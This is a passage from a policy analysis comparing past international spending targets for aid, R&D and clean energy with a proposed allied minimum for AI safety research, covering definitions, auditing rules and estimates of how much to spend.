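Between 2020 and 2022, the UK's reported aid fell by 27% as a share of national income, while aid for purposes other than hosting refugees in the UK fell by 46%. The Treasury partly offset the cost of hosting refugees with an extra £2.5 billion over two financial years.

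The accounting rule also weakened control of costs. The Home Office, which houses asylum seekers, could charge eligible costs to the aid budget without limit, and ICAI found that this reduced the department's incentive to find something cheaper than hotels. In 2023 Britain reported three times as much per asylum seeker as France, Germany and Sweden. Sweden limits refugee costs to 8% of its aid budget, but the British government rejected ICAI's advice to consider a cap.

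These costs can be a legitimate form of humanitarian help. But they rise and fall with the number of arrivals and the price of accommodation, so a higher aid figure may not mean that a government has decided to give more.

### Do peer reviews change aid budgets?

The DAC reviews each member roughly every five or six years. Officials from two other members carry out the review with OECD staff. They study the government's account of its aid, interview ministers, officials and charities, and usually visit a country that receives the money. The committee then discusses the findings and publishes a report with recommendations. The government is free to ignore the recommendations, but the OECD later checks what it has done about them.

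No study appears to have measured the effect of these reviews on aid budgets, but there are reasons to expect it to be small. Much of each review is about how well a donor manages its aid, which matters but doesn't raise the total. The reviewers are also in a weak position to criticize the amount, since 30 of the 34 donors were below 0.7% in 2025.

Pressure from voters and campaigners may matter more than pressure from other governments. Clemens and Moss counted 45 mentions of the target in leading English-language newspapers from 1980 to 1984, and 584 from 2000 to 2004. They suggest that European governments settled on 0.7% in 2005 largely because the press and charities had publicised it so much. The OECD's yearly figures help campaigners compare their government with its neighbours without waiting for a review.

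### Did the target raise aid at all?

Britain provides the best evidence that the target affected spending. In 1999, after nearly three decades in which it was meant to be making its best efforts to reach 0.7%, its aid fell to 0.24% of GNI. After the 2005 promise, aid rose from 0.47% to 0.7% in eight years, despite a financial crisis and deep cuts to other public services. It then stayed at 0.7% rather than rising further, which suggests that the target influenced spending, as the 2% of GDP target did for the NATO members that stopped there.

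There is also some evidence from 2025 that the target affects spending. Only eight of the 34 donors raised their aid that year, including all four that were above 0.7%. But those four may simply be countries whose voters care about aid, and would have kept spending without a UN target.

The results of the 2005 promises favour this second explanation. Six governments made the same promise with the same deadline, and only one kept it. The target cannot explain that difference, but domestic politics can, since Britain's main parties had agreed not to fight over aid. The Netherlands and Britain later fell below 0.7% while the target stayed the same. So the target did little to persuade unwilling governments, but it appears to have given willing ones a level to aim for, and in Britain it probably raised spending for about a decade.

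### How far aid resembles safety research

Like aid, AI safety research can bring much of its benefit to people in other countries, who cannot vote in the country that pays for it. Neither has many beneficiaries at home to defend it, so governments can easily postpone both when money is short. They can do so for years while promising to return to their targets when conditions allow.

AI safety research has an advantage over aid because it also protects the people who pay for it. Ministers can defend it on grounds of national security, which were used to justify cutting aid in 2025. Governments can also spend most of the money at home, where it builds expertise.

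AI safety research also involves much smaller sums than aid. The £60 million a year that Britain had planned for its AI Security Institute is less than half of 1% of its 2025 aid spending. Cutting aid to 0.3% of national income freed enough money for a larger defence budget, whereas closing the institute would free about one hundredth as much. A finance minister has less to gain from cutting such a small budget, although fewer people may notice the cut.

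Aid is easier to define than AI safety research. The OECD's Development Assistance Committee has long had common rules for what counts as aid, and the most disputed item, refugee costs, is easy to spot because the money stays in the donor country. An auditor could learn almost nothing about whether a project counts as safety research from where the money is spent, and would have to judge what each project is for.

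## Have governments met joint targets for research spending?

Two large groups of governments have set joint targets for research spending, and both missed them. EU countries agreed in 2002 to raise spending on research and development to 3% of GDP by 2010, but it was only 2.2% in 2024. In 2015, about twenty governments promised to try to double their clean-energy research budgets within five years. Those budgets rose by about a quarter, according to the more independent of two counts. The figure of $32 billion a year for American AI research was only a recommendation, and federal spending in fiscal 2025 was about a tenth of that.

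### The EU's 3% target

In 2000 the EU launched the European Research Area, a plan for a single market in research. EU member states endorsed the 3% target at a summit in Barcelona two years later, according to the news service Science|Business. They set a deadline of 2010, missed it, and renewed the same target. The current deadline is 2030, which BHAS, the statistics agency of Bosnia and Herzegovina, traces to a recommendation by EU ministers in November 2021.

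Eurostat's *EU spending on R&D exceeded €403 billion in 2024* (2025) puts EU R&D spending in 2024 at €403.1 billion, 62% more than in 2014. But GDP grew almost as fast in cash terms, so R&D spending as a share of GDP rose by only 0.1 percentage points in ten years. At that pace, the EU would need roughly another 80 years to reach its target of 3%. To reach it by 2030, the EU would need an extra €560 billion, according to a European Commission estimate reported in The Brussels Times' *EU faces €560b R&D shortfall as innovation bottlenecks stifle growth* (2026).

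R&D spending varies widely among EU countries. Six spent 3% of GDP or more in 2024: Sweden (3.6%), Belgium (3.4%), Austria (3.3%), Finland (3.2%), Germany (3.1%) and Denmark (3.0%). Seven spent 1% or less, with Romania and Malta lowest at 0.5%. National income explains only part of this variation. Luxembourg is the richest EU country per head and one of the few to give more than 0.7% of national income in aid, yet it spends only 1.0% of GDP on R&D, probably because its economy depends on banks rather than on industries with large laboratories. A country can raise its spending quickly, as Belgium did by adding a percentage point in ten years. But the 3% target applies to the EU as a whole, so it doesn't specify how much Romania or Luxembourg should spend.

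The bigger weakness is that the target covers money governments mostly do not control. Firms accounted for 66.5% of R&D spending in 2024. Governments' own research budgets came to €127.1 billion that year and €130.2 billion in 2025, or 0.69% of GDP, as Fabbri (2026) reports from Eurostat data. To close the whole gap by themselves in 2024, with firms' spending unchanged, governments would have needed about €137 billion more, more than doubling their research budgets.

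Romania's latest figures show that a government may contribute little to progress towards the target. The country's R&D spending rose from 0.46% of GDP in 2024 to 0.52% in 2025, according to Capital's *România a cheltuit peste 10 miliarde de lei pentru cercetare în 2025*. The shares in that article imply that companies' funding rose by about 2.2 billion lei and public funding by about 0.1 billion. Governments can encourage firms to spend more, mainly through tax relief, but the firms still decide how much to spend. Tax relief made up 18% of OECD governments' support for R&D in 2024, up from 6% in 2000.

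Corporate spending can also hide public cuts. According to OECD figures in IT-Online's *Digital firms drive surge in business R&D* (2026), government research budgets fell in 2025, after inflation, by 0.7% in the EU, 3.7% in Japan and 7.8% in the United States. But R&D spending by 60 of the world's largest corporate investors grew by 5.6% that year and by 13.9% in the first half of 2026, led by software and hardware companies. If allies measured AI safety research as a national total, the United States might meet its minimum with money that its AI companies already spend on safety, while a country without such companies would have to pay for all of its minimum from its public budget.

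### Coordination without sanctions

The EU monitors research policy through the European Semester, a yearly cycle in which the Commission reviews each country's economic and budget plans, and the Council of national ministers issues recommendations. According to the Council, 26 of the 27 member states received a recommendation on research and innovation in 2025. Governments face no penalty for ignoring these recommendations, and a criticism that nearly all of them receive causes little embarrassment. The EU's joint research agenda for 2025 to 2027 is also voluntary, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)62* (2025).

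The EU's limits on government deficits are stricter than its 3% target for research spending, because breaking them can lead to fines for countries that use the euro. Research spending adds to the deficit, so a finance minister who cannot satisfy both rules has more reason to meet the deficit limit. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, has asked for research to be exempt from the deficit rules until the EU reaches the 3% target, Science|Business reports. Allies who adopt a minimum for AI safety research would face the same conflict if their finance ministries must follow stricter budget rules.

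The EU recently had a chance to make the target binding when the Commission began preparing a European Research Area Act. Most member states had previously rejected binding legislation on the research area, according to ERA Portal Austria. In early 2026 the Commission was still describing the Act as including national commitments to raise spending, according to The Brussels Times' *EU’s research plan faces calls to dismantle borders, boost funding* (2026). In March, the European Parliament's *Resolution on the upcoming European Research Area (ERA) Act* called for the Act to include the 3% target and national targets.

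The Commission's proposed European Research Area Act, published in December 2026, sets no binding national spending targets. Each country would draw up a research plan covering at least four years and linked to the European Semester, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas propone blindar la libertad científica y ligar fondos a planes* (2026). Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană propune un Act privind Spațiul European de Cercetare* adds that countries would remain free to decide how they fund research. EU-LIFE's *ERA Act proposal* (2026), from an alliance of research institutes, welcomes the Act but wants firmer provisions on investment. Parliament and the Council can still add them, but the Commission proposed no spending obligation even after more than two decades of evidence that a voluntary target was not working. This is a discouraging sign for a binding minimum on AI safety research, which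 would need agreement from many of the same governments.

### Mission Innovation

The closest precedent for minimum spending on AI safety research is Mission Innovation, in which governments promised public research money for a shared benefit, backed by peer pressure. Twenty countries launched it in Paris in November 2015, at the start of the UN climate conference. Together they accounted for 80% of the world's clean-energy R&D budgets, according to Eco-Business' *20 major economies to double clean energy R&D*. The EU and a few more countries joined later.

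According to Mission Innovation, each of its members promised to "seek to double" its public spending on clean-energy research, development and demonstration over five years, and to publish its figures annually. The word "seek" meant that members promised only to try, as in the UN resolution on aid. The pledge was otherwise better designed than the EU's target, because governments controlled the money and the deadline was close enough that many of the ministers who signed could be held to it.

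The members pledged to double their spending before they had agreed on a baseline. At the launch, they were estimated to spend about $10 billion a year, which made the goal $20 billion. Six months later, all the members published their own baselines (U.S. Department of Energy, 2016). These totaled about $15 billion, according to ExchangeMonitor's *GHG Daily Monitor Vol. 1 No. 102*, and the goal rose to $30 billion.

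Two later counts disagree even more. Mission Innovation used its members' own figures. The other count comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that had called for the doubling before governments adopted it. ITIF used mainly data from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which collects energy research budgets under common definitions. The table compares Mission Innovation's published figures for 18 members with those in ITIF's *Mission Innovation, Phase 2* (2023).

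| Count | Baseline | Later total | Increase | Percentage rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission Innovation, 18 members over four years | $8.1bn | $13.0bn | $4.9bn | 60% |
| ITIF, 19 countries and the EU, 2015 to 2020, in 2022 prices | $21.1bn | $26.8bn | $5.7bn | 27% |

The increases in dollars are fairly similar, and Mission Innovation's final figure of $5.8 billion a year is even closer to ITIF's. The percentages differ so much mainly because the baselines differ. ITIF reports a 16% rise, but that is an unweighted average of the members' percentage changes, so Chile's few million dollars count as much as America's billions. Total spending in ITIF's data rose by 27%. By any of these measures, the group fell well short of doubling its spending.

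The two sources also disagree about which governments succeeded. Mission Innovation names six that doubled their spending, while ITIF finds only one that did so by 2020.

| Country | Mission Innovation | ITIF's figure for 2015 to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Doubled | +113% |
| Canada | Doubled | +56% |
| Netherlands | Doubled | +54% |
| Japan | Doubled | +15% |
| Norway | Doubled | −1% |
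| Chile | Doubled | −52% |

Mission Innovation counts money for its members' chosen focus areas, which can be much narrower than clean energy as a whole, and this makes doubling easier. Suppose a government spends $100 million a year on clean-energy research, of which $20 million goes to batteries. If it chooses batteries as its focus and moves $20 million from solar power to batteries, it doubles the spending that counts without spending more overall. There is no proof that any member did this, but outsiders could not rule it out because Mission Innovation gives no sources for its figures, as ITIF complains.

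ITIF's count lacks data for China, India and three other members, and its American figures come from a different agency because the United States stopped reporting to the IEA after 2015. It is still the better guide, because governments did not choose which of their programmes it included.

The disagreement also weakened peer pressure while there was still time for it to work, because ministers whose governments had fallen behind could cite the more favorable report. In its review of the third year, Mission Innovation (2019) said members were "on track", having raised spending by $4.6 billion a year. ITIF (2019) found an increase of only $2.6 billion in the IEA data and estimated that meeting the goal required $9 billion.

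### Did the clean-energy pledge produce additional spending?

A rise of 27% after inflation in five years is a real gain. Axios' *Energy research and development pledges are falling short* (2018) quotes Colin Cunliff of ITIF, who saw "early signs" that Mission Innovation was spurring investment, though he expected growth of about 50% rather than 100%. But budgets might have risen without the pledge, and nearly all the large funders of clean-energy research had joined, so there is no good group of non-members to compare them with.

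The American figures are a strong reason to doubt that the pledge caused spending to rise. The United States supplied $2.4 billion of the $5.7 billion increase, or 43%, far more than any other member. ITIF (2018) reports that by May 2018 the Trump administration had formally withdrawn the American funding pledge and proposed cuts, which Congress rejected. Legislators with their own reasons for funding energy research were therefore responsible for the largest increase. Excluding the United States, total spending rose by 23%.

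Britain is the best evidence that Mission Innovation's target had an effect. It more than doubled its spending, as it had promised, and it was also the only one of six governments to keep the aid promise they made in 2005. Its record may have more to do with how seriously British governments of the period took such targets than with the design of Mission Innovation, because the other members made the same pledge and six of them cut their spending. Spain and France doubled theirs late, in 2021 and 2022. Overall, the evidence supports at most a modest amount of additional spending, concentrated in countries that were already willing to spend more.

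Doubling was also an unfair way to share the work, because governments that already spent more had to add more. Finland spent 0.137% of its GDP on clean-energy research in 2015, the highest share in ITIF's table, and Britain spent 0.022%. By 2020 Finland had cut its budget by 41% and Britain had met its goal, but Finland still spent 0.076% of GDP compared with Britain's 0.049%. A doubling target for AI safety research would have the same problem. Doubling the British institute's planned budget would cost £60 million a year, while a government that spends £1 million could double its budget by adding another £1 million, enough for a few researchers.

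When the five years ended, members started a second phase in 2021 without the doubling goal. They agreed instead to take part in joint projects, attend an annual ministerial meeting and describe their national plans. They noted an IEA estimate that the world needed at least $90 billion of public money by 2026 to demonstrate new energy technologies, but did not divide that sum among themselves. ITIF proposed much firmer terms, under which each member would raise its spending at least twice as fast as its GDP until it reached 0.1% of GDP, report reliable data, and leave the group if it refused. Expulsion might be a weak deterrent, though, since a government that does not want to spend more loses little by leaving.

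### The $32 billion recommendation

The American case involves only one country, which made no commitment. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, to study AI as a security issue. Its final report called on the government to double spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026, according to *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative* (Peterson 2021).

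That was a far steeper path than Mission Innovation's. Doubling a budget once in five years takes growth of about 15% a year, while doubling it every year for five years multiplies it by 32. Because repeated doubling leaves most of the increase until last, the path to $32 billion required only $4 billion in 2023 but $16 billion in 2025. The government spent about $3 billion in 2023, so it could appear to be only a little behind, although only $1.8 billion of that went to programmes with AI as their core focus. In 2025 it spent roughly $3.3 billion, according to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*, about a fifth of what the path required.

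Limits on federal spending are one reason for the stall. In 2024 four senators led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, called for at least $32 billion a year, the same figure. The American Institute of Physics's *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes ‘Emergency’ R&D Surge* reports that they wanted Congress to use emergency appropriations because spending caps left almost no room for an ordinary increase. Their blueprint was also a recommendation. Schumer acknowledged that congressional committees would have to work out the specifics, and the House of Representatives would have had to agree.

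A commitment needs a promise from someone who can provide the money. The commission could only advise, and the four senators could not approve spending without the rest of Congress. The $32 billion shortfall is better evidence that a prominent target has little effect until a government adopts it than evidence about whether commitments work, because no promise was broken. The one-third share that Bengio and colleagues proposed for AI safety is also a target that no government has yet adopted.

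Congress adopted smaller targets in the National AI Initiative Act, which it passed just before the commission reported. The act called for $868 million for the National Science Foundation in fiscal 2021, rising to $1.06 billion in 2025. With the sums for the Department of Energy and NIST, the 2025 total was about $1.4 billion. These were not firm commitments, because Congress decides each year how much money agencies get. But in the first year it let the foundation spend the full amount, which was what the agency had asked for and twice what it had spent on AI in 2019. This target was much easier to meet because it followed a budget that lawmakers were already prepared to approve.

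A one-third minimum for AI safety research would require $1.1 billion of a $3.3 billion annual total, or almost $11 billion of a $32 billion annual total. CSIS doubts that the commission's target is still feasible while federal research budgets are shrinking. It still argues for more public money, partly because companies have weak short-term incentives to fund early work on subjects such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models.

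### Control, baselines and consequences

| Case | Control over the sum | Baseline | What happened after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU 3% target | Governments fund only about a third | Common statistics for all members | Later deadlines and yearly recommendations |
| Mission Innovation | Governments control their own budgets | Each member published its own | Members dropped the doubling goal |
| $32 billion proposal | Congress controls the money but never promised it | The commission's estimate of about $1 billion in 2020 | None, since nobody had made a promise |

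A government can be held accountable for a spending target when it controls the money, but Mission Innovation shows that it may still not spend enough. Good statistics do not ensure progress either, since the EU has had comparable figures for every member for years and the average has barely moved. A minimum for AI safety research could cover only public money, as Mission Innovation did, and use one set of definitions for all participants, as the EU does.

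None of the three cases included penalties, so they can't show whether penalties would have helped. They do give a reason to prefer a minimum level to a percentage increase. A government that promises to double its spending gains from understating its initial spending. If the promise is to spend at least 0.002% of GDP, the initial figure doesn't matter, and a government that already spends that much doesn't have to spend more. But governments then gain from overstating their current spending, as Czechia did when it counted railways as defence.

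## What would count as AI safety research?

Allied governments have no agreed definition of AI safety research, and the definition they choose could matter more than the size of the minimum. In the hypothetical budget below, a government spends $35 million, $145 million or $500 million on AI safety research, depending on what counts. The most workable rule would count research on AI systems themselves and exclude projects that use AI against other threats.

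### One budget, three totals

Suppose a country with a GDP of $2 trillion has promised to spend 0.01% of it, or $200 million a year, on AI safety research. Its budget has ten lines that a minister might describe as AI safety.

| Budget line ($ million) | Cost | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment grants | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Pre-release model testing | 30 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
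| Cyber defence | 120 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Biosecurity | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Bias research | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Robustness of military AI | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Standards work | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Computing power | 50 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Regulator salaries | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Ordinary AI research with a safety chapter | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| **Total** | **500** | **35** | **145** | **500** |

The narrow definition covers research on alignment and new testing methods, plus the computing those projects use. The middle definition adds bias research, standards, all other testing, and work on making military AI reliable in unfamiliar or hostile conditions. The broad definition covers anything that connects AI with safety or security.

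Under the narrow definition, the government must spend another $165 million to meet its commitment. Under the middle one, it must spend another $55 million, all of which could go to military systems. Under the broad one, it already spends two and a half times what it promised, and could abolish its alignment grants and still be $280 million above the minimum.

A narrow definition also has a drawback. Bias research and biosecurity do not count toward the commitment under it, so a finance minister looking for $165 million might cut them first.

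### Is it research?

Governments already have a test for separating research from other activity. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, which sets the definitions for R&D statistics, counts an activity as R&D only if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. For example, routine blood tests for medical checks are not research, but a special programme of blood tests for patients taking a new drug is.

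A safety institute's work on new tests is research, but running a finished test on the next ten models looks more like routine testing, which doesn't count even if researchers do it. Regulators' salaries mostly don't count either, because routine inspection and enforcing standards are not research. In cyber security, inventing a new encryption technique counts as research, unlike applying a standard one.

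Clinical trials offer a precedent for treating pre-release testing more generously. By convention, the first three phases can count as R&D, although their purpose is to check that a drug is safe and effective. Trials after approval count only if they bring a further scientific or technological advance. Allies could adopt the same convention for AI models, which would let a safety institute count most of its pre-release testing. This seems reasonable, since testers often do not know what a new model can do until they try it.

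The five criteria do not distinguish safety research from other research. A project to make chatbots better at selling insurance could meet all of them. They also do not require open publication, so a company can keep its results secret as long as it records them for its own researchers. If allies want research that they can all use, they will have to add a publication requirement.

### Categories in American budgets

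The United States publishes unusually detailed figures on federal computing research, but no total for AI safety. NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), from the programme that coordinates this research, divides it into 12 categories, including AI but not safety. The administration requested $2.8 billion for AI research in fiscal 2026. One of its priorities, the "security and resilience of AI systems", combines interpretability and controllability, which are central to safety, with defence against AI-driven cyberattacks. The supplement gives no separate sum for any of these.

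About $1.8 billion of the request is for projects mainly about AI. The other $1 billion or so is for the AI-related parts of projects in other categories, such as robotics. NITRD puts research on security problems unique to AI, such as flaws in a system's goals that an attacker could exploit, in the main AI category, and it puts general cyber security research elsewhere. Allies could use a similar dividing line.

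Spending figures are harder to check when agencies count only part of a project. The Department of Homeland Security counted 84% of the cyber security research in its 2026 budget request as relevant to AI. At the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, the amount of cyber research counted as AI-related fell from $35.2 million in 2024 to $1.6 million in the 2026 request, a much steeper drop than in its cyber research as a whole. The projects may have changed that much, but outsiders cannot tell from the totals. If a spending minimum depended on such fractions, every agency would have a reason to overestimate them.

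### Counting papers

Counts of published papers give an outside view of the field, although they don't measure spending. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines AI safety research as work focused on making AI systems perform their intended functions "with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. The definition includes work on alignment, robustness, explainability, testing and unwanted bias. It excludes the use of AI to detect cyber intrusions, as well as ordinary AI papers that only add a short impact assessment. The $90 million line at the bottom of the invented budget would therefore not count.

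ETO deliberately made its definition broad. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, an earlier CSET study (Toner and Acharya, 2022), covered only robustness, interpretability and reward learning, which concerns how a system learns what people want from it. According to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, some people in the field welcomed ETO's inclusion of subjects such as bias, while others criticised it. Governments would have the same disagreement when deciding which spending counts towards a commitment.

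ETO's *AI safety*, whose latest figures cover 2019 to 2024, lists 11,829 papers with at least one author at an American organisation. These are 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety papers worldwide. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* lists nearly 200,000 papers on AI in medicine, roughly 10% of all English-language AI research, which implies a total of nearly 2 million AI papers. On that basis, safety's share is about 3%.

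*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) used a language model to classify 55,794 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. It counted fairness and general reliability separately from safety, and found that 4.2% of the papers were about safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure doesn't include the last of that year's conferences. These shares are higher than ETO's, despite the narrower definition, because ETO's total includes papers on AI in medicine and many other applications, which make up a much smaller part of the leading conferences.

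Classification errors also matter. ETO's *Documentation* gives its classifier's precision as 73.1%, so about 27 of every 100 papers it labels as safety research are about something else. Its recall is 79.8%, so it misses about 20 of every 100 real safety papers. If there were 1,000 real safety papers, the classifier would find 798 and wrongly add about 294, for a total of 1,092. That total is only 9% too high because most of the errors cancel out, but a government would still object if the classifier rejected its grants.

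People find the task difficult too. When researchers independently labelled 256 papers that a colleague had already labelled, the two labels matched for 75% of them. A classifier could help an auditor pick out projects that need a closer look, but neither a classifier nor a single human reader is reliable enough to decide whether a country has met its spending commitment.

### From safety to security

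Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) links this to a wider shift among governments toward innovation, sovereignty and competition.

When Britain renamed its institute, it changed the institute's priorities more than its methods. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name in February 2025 and said the institute's work would not change. The institute was to focus on risks such as AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

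The American change went further. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, relaunched the institute in June 2025 as the pro-innovation CAISI. Its new tasks included assessing foreign AI systems and opposing foreign rules that the administration considered burdensome to American companies. CAISI would still test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.

Neither announcement set a new budget, and the British institute's single published figure does not show whether money moved between subjects after the renaming.

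Much safety research can continue under the new security label. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, Kraprayoon (2025) calls for the American government to fund work on unpredictable model behaviour, tests for deception, and the dangers of many AI agents acting together, as well as on protecting chips and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. A test for deception is the same research whether a safety or a security programme funds it, but bias research is more likely to lose its funding.

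### Should cyber and biological defence count?

There is a good argument for counting research on protecting hospitals and detecting new diseases faster. If someone steals a dangerous model, or a company releases one that anybody can modify, research on the model's behaviour may no longer help much, but these defences still would. Voters also understand the threats they address, so ministers may find the spending easier to justify.

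The main argument against counting cyber defence and biosecurity is that governments have strong reasons to fund them without a joint commitment, as with other spending on national resilience. They also cost a lot. In the invented budget, the two together cost $200 million, so if both counted, that government could meet its entire minimum without funding any research on AI systems.

The case against counting defences as AI safety research is stronger. Allies could separate the two by what each project studies. A project that measures whether a model can plan a cyberattack would count, while one that uses a model to find weaknesses in a power grid would not. Governments could still report their spending on defences in a separate category, like NATO's 1.5% for related investment, but it would not count towards the minimum.

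### Can a fund avoid paying for better AI?

Much safety research can also make AI more capable. Alignment training and interpretability can both have this effect, and they account for 48% of the safety papers in the count of conference papers. A fund that rejected every project that might improve capabilities would exclude much of the field.

A fund also cannot choose projects by their results, because it has to decide before anyone knows them. It can consider what problem a project addresses and how the researchers will measure success. ETO already uses a similar approach to classify papers. Its definition usually excludes general improvements in accuracy or efficiency, and a paper that relies heavily on performance gains to show its value is less likely to qualify.

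A fund could go further and require researchers to report both a safety score and a general performance score. Suppose one method cuts harmful answers from 10% to 4% and leaves the model's score on a general test at 70. Another cuts harmful answers from 10% to 8% and raises the test score from 70 to 80. The fund would have good reason to renew the grant for the first method. It could leave the second method to companies, which would probably pay for it because it improves their products so much.

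This kind of screening works best for methods that researchers can test quickly, but it works badly for interpretability, because a discovery about how models store information might help someone build a more powerful model years later. A fund can probably exclude research that is mainly about performance, but it will have to accept that the research it does support will also improve capabilities somewhat.

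### What happened when donors labelled climate aid

Climate aid has the same problem with definitions. Donor governments use labels called Rio markers to tell the OECD whether climate change is a project's principal objective, a significant secondary objective, or not an objective. Some donors count the whole cost of a project with a secondary climate objective towards their climate finance, while others count a fixed share, such as 40%. If a donor builds a $100 million road and the only climate adaptation is $5 million of drains for heavier rain, it might still report $100 million or $40 million as climate finance.

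*Climate Adaptation Finance: Fact or Fiction?*, a 2021 report by the charity CARE, reassessed 112 projects that donors had reported as helping poor countries adapt to climate change. It concluded that 42% of the money should not have been counted. One project, which paid for rebuilding houses after an earthquake in Nepal, is hard to explain as a borderline case. CARE campaigns for more adaptation aid, and its sample covered only about 13% of the global total, so the true rate of over-reporting could be quite different.

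Mistakes probably account for some of this. But an earlier study by the economists Axel and Katharina Michaelowa, *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?* (2011), compared donors' labels with project descriptions and concluded that domestic politics also influenced what governments reported. Governments that want to look generous on climate have a reason to choose the more flattering label.

Outsiders could do these recounts because donors publish a description of each project. CARE could not have found the houses in Nepal from a national total alone.

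### A rule that auditors could apply

An agreement on AI safety research could make it harder for governments to relabel other work as safety research by requiring a closed list of eligible work, a fixed baseline year, a public record of every project, and an outside audit.

A closed list would count only the kinds of work it names. It could include research on alignment, interpretability, robustness and bias; the testing of new models before release; research needed for technical standards; and the computing these projects use. Military research would count only if the government shared the results with its allies. Assuming the invented country does not share its military results, $85 million of its spending would count, and it would need to spend another $115 million. The field changes too quickly for a permanent list, so members would revise it, perhaps every three years, but only by agreement.

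The list could also reserve part of the minimum for open research, so that governments do not put nearly all the new money into testing.

The baseline should be spending in the last full year before negotiations began, so that no government could delay spending to make its later increase look larger. Whenever a government adds an existing project to its count, the auditors should add what that project cost in the baseline year to the baseline. Suppose the invented country later reports $200 million, including $40 million for military research that it was already funding at the same level and has now decided to share. It has met the minimum, but its baseline rises from $85 million to $125 million, so only $75 million is additional spending. The published figures should include both the total and the increase.

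Money that a government moves from other AI research into new safety projects should count as additional safety spending, even if the total research budget stays the same. Kraprayoon suggests that American agencies could move 5 to 10% of their AI research funds to security and assurance. That would be $140 million to $280 million of the $2.8 billion request, although some of that work might fall outside the list.

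Governments should report what they spent, not what their parliaments approved. Blevins, Angert and colleagues (2025), of the Congressional Research Service, point out that some American agency accounts pay for both research and other activities. Congress kept research funding for 2025 at the previous year's level, but the president's budget estimated that research spending would be 5% lower, possibly because agencies were moving money within those accounts.

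For each project, the public record should list the recipient, the amount spent that year, the category and a short description. It should also show whether the government counts the same money towards another promise, such as its NATO target. If a test for dangerous capabilities is too sensitive to describe in public, the government could publish the amount and category and show the details to auditors with security clearance.

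The auditors should work for all the members jointly. They could check every large project and a random sample of the others. For example, suppose a government reports 400 projects of $500,000 each, or $200 million, and the auditors examine 100 of them and reject 15. That suggests a true total of about $170 million, with a margin of error from roughly $158 million to $182 million. The whole range is below the reported $200 million, so sampling error alone does not explain the shortfall.

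Informed readers disagree on how to classify a quarter of papers, so two auditors should judge each project separately, and a third should decide when they differ. The auditors should publish their reasons and name the rejected projects, which NATO did not do when it turned down Czech transport spending. Other governments could then consult the decisions on similar projects before preparing their own figures.

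## How large should the minimum be, and could researchers use the money?

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) concludes that in most scenarios the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the danger from AI. That is more than $310 billion, or about 94 times what the federal government spent on all AI research in fiscal 2025. The calculation depends on a guess about how much the spending would reduce that danger, and the March 2025 draft appears to leave out most of the cost. A minimum of about 0.01% of GDP is easier to defend, and researchers could probably use that much if it reached them over several years.

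### From the value of a life to 1% of GDP

American agencies that set safety rules value a life at around $10 million, based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

Jones assumes a 1% chance that advanced AI kills everyone. At $10 million a life, removing that risk is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). Jones spreads that sum over the next decade or two, when the danger would arise, and gets 5 to 10% of income a year. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%. Jones admits the analogy is loose, because the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

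The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, which no budget can promise to do. Jones therefore has to assume how far spending would lower it. In the baseline case, half the risk will remain whatever anyone spends, and spending one entire year's GDP would halve the rest. If X is total spending, measured in years of GDP, the remaining risk is

0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^X

With no spending, the risk is 1%. Spending one year's GDP lowers it to 0.75%, and spending two years' GDP lowers it to 0.625%. Jones then calculates that another dollar spent on safety is worth as much as another dollar of consumption when safety spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

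Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, instead of 50% | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
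| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

Counting people not yet born changes optimal spending the most. Adding one future generation the size of today's population nearly doubles it. The assumptions about effectiveness matter most to anyone who doubts the result, because they can reduce optimal spending to zero. If spending a year's GDP would remove 20% of the removable risk, optimal spending is 7.2% of GDP, but Jones notes that it is zero if the figure is 10%. There is very little evidence for choosing between those two figures. A commenter on *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rightly asked what Jones had assumed about risk reduction per dollar.

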